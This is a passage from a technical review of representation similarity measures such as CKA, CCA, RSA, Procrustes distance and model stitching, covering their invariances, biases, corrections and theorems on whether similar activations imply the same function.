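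*Orthogonal Procrustes distance* treats the activations as two clouds of points. It rotates one cloud, reflecting it if that helps, until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measures the remaining gap:

d² = min_Q ‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖_*

Q ranges over all rotations and reflections, and ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches space in each direction. Researchers usually centre both clouds and scale them to the same size, which keeps d² between 0 and 2. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity scores, also includes a stricter version in which Q can only reorder neurons.

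| Score | What it compares | Rotating, reflecting or reordering neurons | Multiplying all activations by one number | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA with Euclidean distance | Distances between inputs | Ignored | Ignored | Changes the score |
| Linear CKA | Centred dot products between inputs | Ignored | Ignored | Changes the score |
| CCA | Best-correlated weighted sums of neurons | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
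| Procrustes | Gap left after the best rotation | Ignored | Ignored after scaling to equal size | Changes the score |

The row for RSA depends on which distance is used to compare activations. Many studies use one minus the correlation between two inputs' activations, and rotating the activations can change that distance.

An invertible linear map mixes or stretches neurons' activations in a way that another linear map can undo, for instance by multiplying one neuron's activations by 100. A good argument for ignoring such maps is that the next layer could compensate by dividing its weights for that neuron by 100. One of the two reasons Kornblith and colleagues give against ignoring them is that training is sensitive to scale. Networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar high-variance directions, and a score that ignores all invertible linear maps can't distinguish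 networks that match in those directions from networks that match only in directions with very little variance.

Their other reason is a theorem that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, any score that is unchanged by invertible linear maps gives the same value for every table of full rank. A table has full rank here if no input's activations are a weighted sum of the others'. When two such tables X and Y are square, the map X⁻¹Y turns X into Y, so the score must be the same for both. On 500 images, CCA therefore can't distinguish a trained layer of 1,000 neurons from random numbers.

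Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that ignoring rotations and reflections is reasonable for activations but not for outputs. Suppose one classifier labels every cat "cat" and every dog "dog", and another swaps the two labels. Swapping the two output columns is a reflection, so CKA between the classifiers' outputs is 1, although they disagree on every input.

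### Small directions that decide the output

CKA can also be high when a layer has lost the information that decides the output. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite the score in terms of each layer's *principal components*, the uncorrelated directions in which its activations vary:

CKA = Σ_ij λ_i μ_j (u_i · v_j)² / (√(Σ_i λ_i²) × √(Σ_j μ_j²))

The vectors u_i and v_j describe how the inputs are spread along each component, and λ_i and μ_j are proportional to the variance along it. The version of CCA that averages squared correlations has the same form but gives all components equal weight. CKA multiplies λ by μ, so if two layers share a component that has 100 times the variance of another in both layers, that component counts 10,000 times as much.

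Suppose a layer with two neurons gives four inputs the activations (10, 0.1), (10, −0.1), (−10, 0.1) and (−10, −0.1), and the model answers "yes" when the second number is positive. Deleting the second neuron makes inputs 1 and 2 identical, and likewise 3 and 4. No later layer can then recover the answers, so accuracy falls to chance. But the sums of squares for the two neurons are 400 and 0.04, so

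CKA = 400 / √(400² + 0.04²) ≈ 0.999999995

Procrustes distance also barely changes (d² is about 0.0001). RSA stays close to 1 with Pearson correlation but falls to 0.87 with Spearman because the deletion turns slightly different distances into ties.

The scores differ more when the second neuron's activations are larger. If they are 5 and −5, the neuron accounts for a fifth of the layer's variance, and deleting it still leaves CKA at 0.97 but raises d² to 0.21.

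Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, looked for the same weakness in trained networks. They wanted a score to respond to changes that affect behaviour (sensitivity) but not to changes that don't (specificity). To measure sensitivity, they took the last layer of BERT, a 2018 language model, and deleted its principal components one by one, smallest first. At each stage they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict from the activations whether a film review was positive. They counted a change as detectable once the score showed a larger difference than it does between two BERTs trained from different random starting weights.

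| Score | Share of components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy, from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Chance is 50%, so CKA did not register the damage until the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

PWCCA did worst on specificity. It placed layer 7 of one BERT farther from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own network. A researcher relying on it would have concluded that the random starting weights matter more than depth. CKA could distinguish the other network's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the first, and Procrustes could distinguish layers four or five apart.

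Random starting weights sometimes do affect behaviour, so Ding and colleagues also built a more quantitative test. For large collections of networks, they measured how well each score ranked the differences in behaviour. These are some of the rank correlations for language models, where 1 would be a perfect ranking:

| What varied between the models | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
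| Layer and random start | Probe for sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Deleted components and random start | Probe for sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Random start of fine-tuning | Accuracy on sentences with misleading word overlap | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Random start of all training | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Random start of all training | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

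No score was best on every test, but Procrustes was always close to the best where any score did well. The row on misleading word overlap is encouraging because the scores were related to out-of-distribution accuracy even though they were computed on ordinary sentences. But the last two rows show that when both stages of training varied, no score was closely related to how the models behaved on unfamiliar sentences.

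### Changing the score while keeping the behaviour

The example with the activation of 20 has a general form. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, copy a centred set of activations and move some of the points in the copy by the same distance in the same direction. As that distance grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

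ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖² / s × √D

Here ρ is the share of points that stay fixed, m is the average of those points, s is the average squared length of all the points, and D is an estimate of how many dimensions the activations effectively use. In the example, three of the four points stay fixed, m is −1/3, s is 2.5 and D is 1, so the limit is 3 × (1/9)/2.5, or about 0.13. Moving one point among tens of thousands can bring CKA close to zero. The shift has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of movement.

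Davari and colleagues tested this on a network that sorts small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. They took its last-layer activations for 10,000 training images and moved a subset of them in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to nearly zero, although the same linear classifier could label more than 90% of the images correctly before and after the move. Moving the activations for a single image also lowered CKA sharply, but only if they were moved very far.

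Researchers often display the CKA between every pair of layers in a network as a map. Davari and colleagues retrained a network to match maps they had chosen, with one penalty for changing its outputs and another for departing from the map. The original network was 85.9% accurate. Retrained versions were 85.4% accurate with high CKA between the first and last layers, 85.5% with high CKA between all layers, and 85.4% with low CKA between all layers. They also produced maps in the shape of a Christmas tree, a carrot and a goblin, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. In one of these networks, they found that training had moved part of a single class far from everything else, much as in the theorem.

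These experiments show that two networks can have low CKA but similar accuracy, or high CKA but different accuracy. They don't show how often this happens in networks that weren't trained to produce such a mismatch. Networks with similar accuracy can also give different outputs on the same inputs. Davari and colleagues say that they don't mean to discredit CKA and that some of these changes may not arise in many applications. They advise particular caution when researchers don't know or control how a model was produced, as with many models downloaded from the internet. The same caution applies to a student model whose training rewarded high CKA with its teacher.

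High scores can be misleading even without deliberate manipulation. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained network with one trained on random labels and with an untrained one. The early layers had fairly high CKA in both comparisons, although their filters looked very different and were not equally useful for classification. Kornblith and colleagues had found much lower similarity between trained and untrained networks. An untrained network's score evidently depends on the architecture and the data, so researchers have to measure it for each comparison.

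### One pixel that imitates a visual system

Two systems can also score highly because two properties of the test inputs happen to vary together. Suppose one system responds only to how shiny an object is and another only to its shape. If the shiny objects in the test set are also round and the dull ones angular, both systems will place the same objects close together. Dujmović and colleagues call this a *mimic effect*.

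To show that it can occur in real networks, they trained an image classifier normally on CIFAR-10 and measured the distances between its activations for the ten classes. They then added one coloured pixel to every image, in a position that identified the class, and chose the ten positions so that classes with similar activations in the normal network had pixels close together. A second network, trained on these images, learned to use only the pixel. Its accuracy was almost perfect with the pixel and close to chance without it, whereas the normal network ignored the pixel.

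The RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two normally trained networks when the test images had the pixel, but low when they didn't. It was also much lower when the researchers arranged the pixels so that their distances did not match the normal network's. Dujmović and colleagues call this dependence on the test set a *modulation effect*.

The researchers repeated the experiment with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques, using a small white patch instead of a pixel. A network that relied only on the patch matched the recordings as well as a network trained on natural photographs did. In both experiments, however, they used the target system's distances to choose where to put the pixel or patch, and an ordinary dataset is unlikely to have positions that match those distances.

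Their final experiment removed this advantage by positioning the pixels according to common-sense categories, without using brain data. Pixels for animate things were closer to each other than to pixels for inanimate things, and pixels for faces were close together. The resulting network matched recordings from human visual cortex as well as a normally trained network did, while random positions gave a significantly lower score. Many visual properties follow such categories. For example, cats and dogs resemble each other in colour, texture and shape more than either resembles a ship. Any of these properties could therefore produce a high RSA score.

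Dujmović and colleagues don't claim to have found such a confound in existing studies. A later paper on the same problem, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, contrasts high RSA scores with these networks' failure to explain most psychology experiments on vision.

A shared pattern of similarities doesn't show that two systems use the same steps, even if they represent the world in the same way because, as some philosophers and cognitive scientists would argue, a representation just is a pattern of similarities. The pattern also changed when the pixel was removed from the test images. CKA has the same problem, because a confound that produces the same arrangement of inputs will also produce similar Gram matrices.

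### Small samples and wide layers

CKA can be high even for unrelated activations if the layers are wide and the inputs few. Suppose two layers with d neurons each produce independent random numbers with a variance of 1. The diagonal entries of a Gram matrix are each input's dot product with itself, so they are all positive and close to d. The other entries are positive or negative at random, with an average square of about d. When the two matrices are multiplied entry by entry, the diagonal contributes about nd² and the rest roughly cancels out. The squares in each matrix add up to about nd² + n²d, so

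expected CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

With 1,000 neurons, this is about 0.09 for 10,000 inputs and 0.5 for 1,000 inputs. Real activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, which lowers the figure but doesn't remove the problem. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this problem can make larger models look more alike simply because they are wider.

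One correction removes the diagonal. Let K̃ and L̃ be the uncentred Gram matrices with zeros on the diagonal, and let k_i and l_i be the sums of their rows. The sum of products in CKA then becomes

[Σ_ij K̃_ij L̃_ij + (Σ_i k_i)(Σ_i l_i)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σ_i k_i l_i/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

The last two terms inside the brackets do the centring. For a fixed set of neurons, this estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many samples of inputs equals the value for unlimited inputs. Using it in both the numerator and denominator of CKA gives a score close to zero, and sometimes slightly negative, for unrelated layers. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no exactly unbiased estimate of CKA exists, although this score is often called "unbiased CKA". Squared Procrustes distance has no exactly unbiased estimate either.

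Gröger and colleagues use a more general correction that works with any similarity score. They shuffle the rows of Y, so that the activations for a cat in one model are paired with those for, say, a bridge in the other, and compute the score again. Repeating this 200 times shows which scores arise by chance. They combine these with the real score, sort all 201, and use the 191st from the bottom as a threshold τ. The corrected score is

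max((score − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

If the raw score is 0.6 and τ is 0.5, for example, the corrected score is 0.2. A perfect score stays at 1.

Searching for the best-matching layers inflates the score further. Comparing a 12-layer model with a 24-layer one gives 288 pairs of layers, and the highest of 288 chance scores will usually be well above the average. Correcting each pair separately doesn't account for this search, so the researcher has to apply each shuffle to every layer, record the highest score across all pairs, and use these highest scores to set the threshold.

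Gröger and colleagues applied the method to the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a 2024 proposal that networks become more alike as they grow more capable, even when some process images and others text. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. Some layers had eight times as many neurons as images, a ratio at which the formula for random activations gives a CKA of 0.89. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 before correction to 0.45 after, and the researchers found no systematic increase in corrected CKA with model size. With Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39.

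A score based on shared neighbours still showed similarity after correction. It measures how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Its correlation with the language model's ability stayed near 0.85. Chance has little effect on this score, because two unrelated models would share only about 10/1,023, or 1%, of their neighbours, however wide they are. A version of CKA that emphasises short distances showed no similarity after correction. Gröger and colleagues conclude that more capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other, but not on how close, which they call the Aristotelian view.

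Passing a shuffling test is weak evidence that a simplified model works like the original. The test only checks whether two layers have anything in common, and two layers that respond to the same photographs almost always do. It wouldn't have exposed the single-pixel network, because that network's similarity to the normal one wasn't due to chance in sampling. It also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, so photographs taken from the same few videos would need a more restricted shuffle.

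Xiong and colleagues take a different approach and measure the distance between the two Gram matrices instead of their cosine. With both matrices centred and divided by the number of neurons, their *centred kernel distance* (CKD) is

CKD² = average over all i and j of (K_ij − L_ij)²

Expanding the square gives three terms, and because each has an unbiased estimate, so does their sum. CKA divides one such term by the others, and a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased. Neuroscientists face a further source of bias because they record only some of the neurons in a brain region. Comparing K with itself also pairs each recorded neuron with itself, which makes the result too large. The new estimate leaves out these pairs. Someone comparing two particular layers of an artificial network can read every neuron and needs to correct only for the limited number of inputs.

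Xiong and colleagues also bound the variance of the estimate. It is at most a constant times CKD² × ε + ε², where ε = 1/M + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y, M is the number of inputs, and N_X and N_Y are the numbers of neurons sampled from the two systems. The bound's rate doesn't depend on how complex the inputs are. With 1,000 inputs and 100 neurons from each system, ε is 0.021. Using 10,000 inputs reduces it only to 0.0201, so recording more neurons would help more.

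The tradeoff is that CKD, unlike CKA, depends on scale. Doubling all of one layer's activations changes CKD, and it has no fixed maximum. Xiong and colleagues argue only that researchers can estimate CKD reliably from limited data, and they don't recommend it over other scores in general.

### Where CKA works, and how to report it

Kornblith and colleagues designed CKA to find which layers correspond when two networks start from different random weights, a narrower job than showing that the networks compute the same thing. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier and, for each layer in one copy, looked for the most similar layer in another. With CKA, the most similar layer was the one at the same depth 99.3% of the time. The figure was 45.4% when similarity was measured by how well linear regression predicted one layer from the other, and between 1.4% and 15.1% for the CCA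 methods. CKA's advantage was smaller in transformers, where all the scores did reasonably well and one form of CCA was among the best.

CKA also helped to diagnose a network that was too deep. When Kornblith and colleagues made an image classifier eight times deeper, CKA showed that more than half of its layers were very similar to the last one. They confirmed the problem by training a simple classifier on each layer and finding that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

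In both cases the researchers compared CKA values with one another, under nearly the same conditions for every layer. Many of the biases then matter less, because they affect all the values similarly. But calling a simplified model faithful because its CKA with the original is 0.9 assumes that 0.9 means something by itself. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) observes that CKA values have no intuitive meaning, unlike scores from stitching, which joins part of one network to part of another and tests whether the combined network works.

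Reference scores can help readers interpret a similarity score. Suppose a student's layer 3 has a CKA of 0.82 with layer 6 of the original model. That is impressive if two copies of the original, trained from different random weights, score 0.85 with each other and an untrained student scores 0.2, but much less so if the untrained student scores 0.75. A report should give these figures, along with which inputs were used and how many, the widths of the layers, the version of the score, and whether the researcher chose the layers in advance or searched for the best match.

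Two more checks address the weaknesses shown in the worked examples. Recomputing the score without the few inputs with the largest activations shows whether outliers are responsible for it. Deleting small principal components from the original model's activations at that layer, then running the rest of the model, shows whether the model's outputs depend on directions that barely affect CKA.

Davari et al. and Dujmović et al. both recommend using more than one measure. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), for example, uses both CKA and RSA and reports a correlation of 0.91 between their results across brain regions. However, CKA gave relatively higher values in a region that responds to objects and lower ones in early visual areas, which the study attributes to CKA's emphasis on a few dominant directions.

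The wording of the conclusion also matters. Dujmović and colleagues ask researchers to write that two systems have similar representational geometries, not that the systems are similar. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) takes high CKA between successive layers of one network as evidence that the later layers add little refinement, but states that this doesn't show that they copy their input unchanged.

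A claim about a simplified model also still needs the output tests described earlier, which would have exposed the single-pixel network at once.

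## Whether similar activations imply the same function

Similar activations do not in general guarantee the same function, nor do different activations guarantee a different one, so a good similarity score cannot settle whether a simplified model is faithful. The simplest counterexamples are two-layer networks with no nonlinearity between the layers, which also show what extra conditions would make these inferences valid.

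### Same outputs, different activations

Suppose a network multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ to get its hidden activations h, then multiplies h by a matrix W₂ to get its output y:

h = W₁x, y = W₂h

For any invertible matrix Q, we can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The hidden activations become Qh, but the output stays the same for every input because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x.

Here is an example with two neurons, where semicolons separate the rows of each matrix:

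W₁ = [10, 0; 0, 1], W₂ = [0.1, 0; 0, 1], Q = [0.1, 0; 0, 10]

The new matrices are QW₁ = [1, 0; 0, 10] and W₂Q⁻¹ = [1, 0; 0, 0.1]. Both networks return their input unchanged:

| Input | Activations before | Activations after | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (10, 1) | (1, 10) | (1, 1) |
| (1, −1) | (10, −1) | (1, −10) | (1, −1) |
| (−1, 1) | (−10, 1) | (−1, 10) | (−1, 1) |
| (−1, −1) | (−10, −1) | (−1, −10) | (−1, −1) |

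The nearest neighbour of (1, 1) in the hidden layer is (1, −1) before the change and (−1, 1) after it. Linear CKA between the two versions of the layer is 3,200/160,016, or 0.02.

Two networks can also have identical activations at one layer and compute different functions, because their later layers can differ. If W₁ stays the same and W₂ changes sign, the hidden activations are identical and every similarity score for them is perfect, but every output has the opposite sign.

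CCA would give the two layers in the table a perfect score, because applying an invertible linear map to a layer doesn't change its CCA score. But a hidden layer can also carry information that the task doesn't need and that the next layer cancels or doesn't use. No linear map can recover that information from a layer that lacks it, so two networks with the same outputs can get low similarity scores even from methods based on linear maps.

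### Which solutions fix the activations

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derive every pair of matrices with which a two-layer linear network fits its training data as well as possible. They divide these solutions into four classes according to what else the matrices minimise, such as the sum of their squared entries.

| Class | What it minimises besides training error | Gram matrix of the hidden activations |
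|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Nearly arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Size of the product W₂W₁ | Nearly arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the hidden activations plus size of W₂ | Unique for the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | Unique for the training data |

To show how freely activations can vary in the first two classes, Braun and colleagues used a task of learning where items belong in a hierarchy. They found a perfect solution whose hidden activations, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant. In the last two classes, the activations can only be rotated or reflected, which doesn't change the Gram matrix. However, the two classes have different Gram matrices. With minimum representation-norm, items close together in the hierarchy have similar activations. With minimum weight-norm, the similarities also depend on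 the statistics of the inputs. Comparing a solution from each class with RSA therefore gives an imperfect score even when both compute the same function.

In simulations, how well linear regression predicted one network's activations from another's depended more on the class of solution than on whether the networks computed the same function. RSA scores involving a solution from the first two classes fluctuated unpredictably as the weights moved among equally good solutions.

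Braun and colleagues then asked what might push a network towards the classes with a unique Gram matrix. Good performance on new data doesn't, and neither does robustness to noise in the input. Noise in the weights does. The extra error from each kind of noise shows why:

input noise: proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖²

weight noise: proportional to ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

Here X holds the training inputs, and the second line assumes noise scaled to the sizes of the inputs and outputs. Input noise passes through the whole network, so its effect depends only on the product W₂W₁, in which Q cancels. Noise in W₂ is multiplied by the hidden activations and noise in W₁ by W₂, so the effect of weight noise also depends on how the product is factored into the two matrices.

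Both networks in the table have a weight-noise total of 404 + 1.01, or about 405. If W₁ and W₂ are both the identity matrix, the network computes the same function with a total of 8 + 2 = 10. The lowest possible total is 8, and all the solutions that reach it have the same Gram matrix. The input-noise penalty is the same for all of these networks.

Ordinary training may rarely find the arbitrary solutions. Braun and colleagues note that gradient descent, the standard training method, may favour solutions with small weights (low-norm solutions), and developers often penalise large weights. They regard this preference as a bias of particular training methods that researchers have to justify in each case.

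### Redundant neurons

In networks with a nonlinear function between layers, such as replacing negative numbers with zero (*ReLU*), an arbitrary Q would change the output. Other changes would leave the output the same, such as duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10, or adding a neuron whose outgoing weights are zero.

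Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, prove that a broad class of such changes to networks with one hidden layer comes down to adding, duplicating and scaling the neurons' activation patterns. The effect on similarity scores follows from writing the Gram matrix as a sum over neurons:

K = Σ_j v_j v_jᵀ

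A layer's Gram matrix is the sum of v_j v_jᵀ over its neurons, where v_j lists neuron j's activations on all the inputs. A neuron that has no effect on the next layer still contributes a term, and if its activations are large enough, that term dominates the sum. Using small networks that solve XOR, Theiss and colleagues built pairs of networks that computed exactly the same function but had almost uncorrelated Gram matrices. They also built pairs that computed different functions but had highly correlated Gram matrices.

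This freedom grows with the number of spare neurons. As in the linear case, choosing the smallest-norm solution can remove it, under conditions that Theiss and colleagues specify. Each pattern then counts in the Gram matrix according to its contribution to the output. Because of this freedom, a low similarity score between an original model and a simplified one is weak evidence that they compute different functions until the researcher has checked whether neurons with little downstream effect caused the low score.

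Braun and colleagues tried a looser version of the same manipulation on a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons that classified MNIST handwritten digits. They changed its weights until the activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while keeping the predicted label for every training image the same. In separate tests, networks with rescaled, duplicated or idle neurons computed exactly the same function as the originals but lost accuracy faster when noise was added to their weights.

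### Close outputs, dissimilar last layers

Most classifiers and language models compute the logit for a label y as a dot product f(x)·g(y), where f(x) is the last layer's activations for the input x and g(y) is a learned vector for the label. If two such models have last layers of the same size and give identical probabilities on every input, their last-layer activations differ only by an invertible linear map. This known theorem assumes that the activations and the label vectors use every available dimension. Separately trained networks almost never have exactly the same outputs, so we also need to know what follows when their outputs are only close.

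Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that the conclusion fails if the probabilities are only close in KL divergence. A small version of their construction has two-dimensional activations and four labels. Model A puts "cat" in the east, "dog" in the north, "lorry" in the west and "ship" in the south. Model B swaps "dog" and "lorry". For each image, the activations are one unit long and point towards the correct label, and the label vectors have length ρ. A photograph of a cat then gets these logits:

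| | cat | dog | lorry | ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | ρ | 0 | −ρ | 0 |
| Model B | ρ | −ρ | 0 | 0 |

The KL divergence works out the same for all four kinds of image:

KL = ρ(1 − e^(−ρ)) / (e^ρ + 2 + e^(−ρ))

This is 0.13 when ρ is 3 and 0.0005 when ρ is 10, and it approaches zero as ρ grows. The activations don't depend on ρ, so linear CKA and the average CCA correlation are both 0.5 for every ρ. No linear map can turn one model's activations into the other's, because cats and lorries are opposite each other in model A and a linear map would keep them opposite, but they are at right angles in model B.

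KL divergence multiplies each label's log ratio by its probability, so disagreement about very unlikely labels barely affects the total. In Nielsen and colleagues' simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the label vectors grew, while the average CCA correlation stayed at or below 0.001.

They found a similar rearrangement in two CIFAR-10 classifiers with two-dimensional last layers. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one network and between cars and horses in the other. The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the average CCA correlation was only 0.55. This shows that about equally good models can have different activations, but the KL divergence between these two was about 1.1. The evidence that activations can differ even when the divergence is tiny comes from constructed models.

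A stricter distance between outputs can guarantee that the last layers are similar. The *log-likelihood variance distance* compares the models' log-probabilities after rescaling, and an unlikely label can affect it as much as a likely one. If this distance is at most ε and some technical conditions hold, the last layers' dissimilarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. With 768 dimensions, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.00065. Even with two dimensions, the CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for the bound to apply.

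Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler measure. They centre each model's logits so that they average zero, and define

d² = average over inputs of Σ_y (logit_A(y) − logit_B(y))²

In the four-label example, d² is 2ρ², so it rises from 18 to 200 as the KL divergence falls from 0.13 to 0.0005. When d² is small compared with the variance of the logits in the weakest direction the model uses, the average CCA correlation must be high.

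KL divergence limits d only if neither model gives any label a probability below some τ:

d² ≤ (4 ln(τ)² / τ) × KL

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. A low KL divergence between a language model and its simplified version is therefore almost no evidence that their last layers are alike, and researchers who need to show that should compare the logits directly. These theorems cover only the last layer, and Nielsen and colleagues note that comparable results for earlier layers are an open problem.

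### When hard tasks force networks to agree

These counterexamples seem to conflict with the many experiments in which separately trained networks turn out alike. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) suggest that networks turn out alike because a hard enough task has few efficient solutions. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant turns one into the other, and strongly aligned if their individual neurons match except for order and scale.

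Their first theorem shows when weak alignment forces strong alignment. Suppose one network applies ReLU to two numbers, a and b, and another applies it to a + b and a − b. Before ReLU, each layer's values are a linear map of the other's. After ReLU, the first network's activations have creases where a or b is zero, and the second's have creases where a equals b or −b. The next layer in each network has the same creases, and a linear map can't move them, so the two networks can't be weakly aligned at that layer too. If two networks are weakly aligned at both layers, their neurons must have the same creases and therefore match.

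The argument only covers neurons that make a difference, meaning that inputs fall on both sides of the crease and the next layer reads the result. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by m, the smallest number of such neurons with which a layer can solve it to a given accuracy. For a layer with d neurons,

share of neurons that match ≥ m/d

If a layer has 1,000 neurons and the task needs at least 800, at least 80% of the layer's neurons match. If the task needs only 100, only 10% are guaranteed to match.

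A second theorem assumes only weak alignment at the last layer. If every layer is minimal, with no redundant neurons, then the neurons must also match in every earlier layer. Exceptions exist, but they occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights. When the last layers match only approximately, the squared error can grow by a factor of L² with each layer back, where L depends on the network. If L were 2, going back ten layers could multiply the squared error by about a million. Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated these factors for real networks.

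The theory is compatible with the counterexamples because minimality excludes duplicated and idle neurons. Yamins and Nayebi accept that such neurons can make RSA and CKA scores arbitrarily low even between networks whose neurons match, and they describe ways to remove this effect before scoring. In transformers, they derive matching for MLP neurons and attention heads, but only weak alignment for the residual stream.

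Whether trained networks are close to minimal is an open empirical question. Yamins and Nayebi argue that language models keep improving as they get larger, which suggests that the added neurons are useful, but they say estimating m would require experiments such as pruning. They also assume that training doesn't steer networks towards the rare exceptions. Given these gaps, their suggestion that researchers stop looking for the right similarity metric seems premature.

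The theory is especially hard to apply to simplified models. If a student with the same number of layers solves the task as well as the original with half as many neurons in one layer, then m is at most half of the original's width there, and the first theorem can guarantee matches for at most half of the original's neurons. The more neurons can be removed without hurting performance, the further the original was from minimal. The backward argument also requires the last layers to be aligned, which a low KL divergence doesn't establish.

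### Stitching one network to another

*Model stitching* tests whether one network's later layers can use another network's activations. The researcher takes the front part of one network and the end part of another, freezes both, and trains a small map T between them:

stitched(x) = end(T(front(x)))

T is usually a linear map plus a constant, applied identically at every image position or to every token. If the stitched network performs about as well as the network that supplied its later layers, researchers usually conclude that the two layers T connects represent similar information.

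*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) distinguishes two ways of training T. *Task loss matching* adjusts T so that the stitched network's final outputs are correct or match those of the network that supplied the end part. *Direct matching* uses regression to bring T's result as close as possible to the activations that the end part normally receives, without involving the final outputs.

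*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds the error of a stitched network in terms of the kernel alignment between the layers, a quantity closely related to CKA. Any such bound must account for later layers that depend on small differences, as in the earlier example where deleting a neuron ruined the model's answers but barely changed CKA.

### When the map does the work

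A successful stitch may owe more to T than to any similarity between the layers. *Model Stitching*, a 2022 workshop paper, reported unexpectedly high accuracy, including when the front part ended at a late layer and the end part began at a much earlier one. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, then ran a very basic check on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which was whether each layer comes out as most similar to itself. They also repeated Kornblith and colleagues' test of matching layers at the same depth in a retrained copy. The table gives the share of layers that passed, for a convolutional network and a vision transformer:

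| Method | Itself, convolutional | Itself, transformer | Retrained copy, convolutional | Retrained copy, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, scored by remaining distance | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |

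Balogh and Jelasity started training T from the direct-matching solution, which leaves the activations unchanged when a layer is stitched to itself. Training on the task then moved T away from that solution. They trained detectors to recognise unusual activations, and in most cases these could completely separate the stitched activations from those the end part normally receives. T was producing out-of-distribution activations that happened to give the right labels. Direct matching mostly avoided this because it fits T to produce activations like the usual ones.

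Researchers disagree about what a failed stitch shows. Balogh and Jelasity think a failure under task loss matching is good evidence that two layers are not functionally similar, since even a map trained for the purpose couldn't make them compatible. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, object that training may have failed to find a good map that exists. A failure is stronger evidence if the researcher has tried several starting points and training settings.

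### When different information serves equally well

Smith and colleagues also stitched together networks that can't have been using the same information. They trained one network on plain squares of colour and another on grey handwritten digits, then trained T to send each colour to a digit. The digit network was 99.0% accurate on its own task. With the colour network as its front part, the stitched network sorted the colours with 100% accuracy at every layer they tried, although the colour images contained no digits.

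They also got high accuracy without a front network. For each class, they chose a random vector, added noise to it, and passed the result through T into a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy was below 5% at the first two positions they tried, 96.59% at the third and 100% at the last three, compared with the classifier's usual 76.13% on photographs. In another experiment, they cut a digit network in two and rejoined the halves with a map trained to make the network label every 7 as an 8, every 8 as a 9 and so on. This worked well in the later layers.

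Smith and colleagues think these stitches worked largely because the activations formed well-separated clusters. The geometry supports this. In a layer with at least nine dimensions, a linear map plus a constant can almost always move the centres of ten clusters to any ten points. T can therefore move each cluster into a region that the end part assigns to a class, whatever the clusters represent. Accuracy fell when the researchers added more noise, making the clusters overlap.

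Smith and colleagues also ran a conventional test of stitching, which addresses the possible objection that nobody would normally test it on noise or on a task that the end part never learned. They used coloured digits whose class could be identified from either colour or shape. A network that had learned to classify by colour stitched successfully into one that had learned to classify by shape. Some shape information may have leaked through the colour network, so they then removed the digits altogether.

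### Adding a test of what each network ignores

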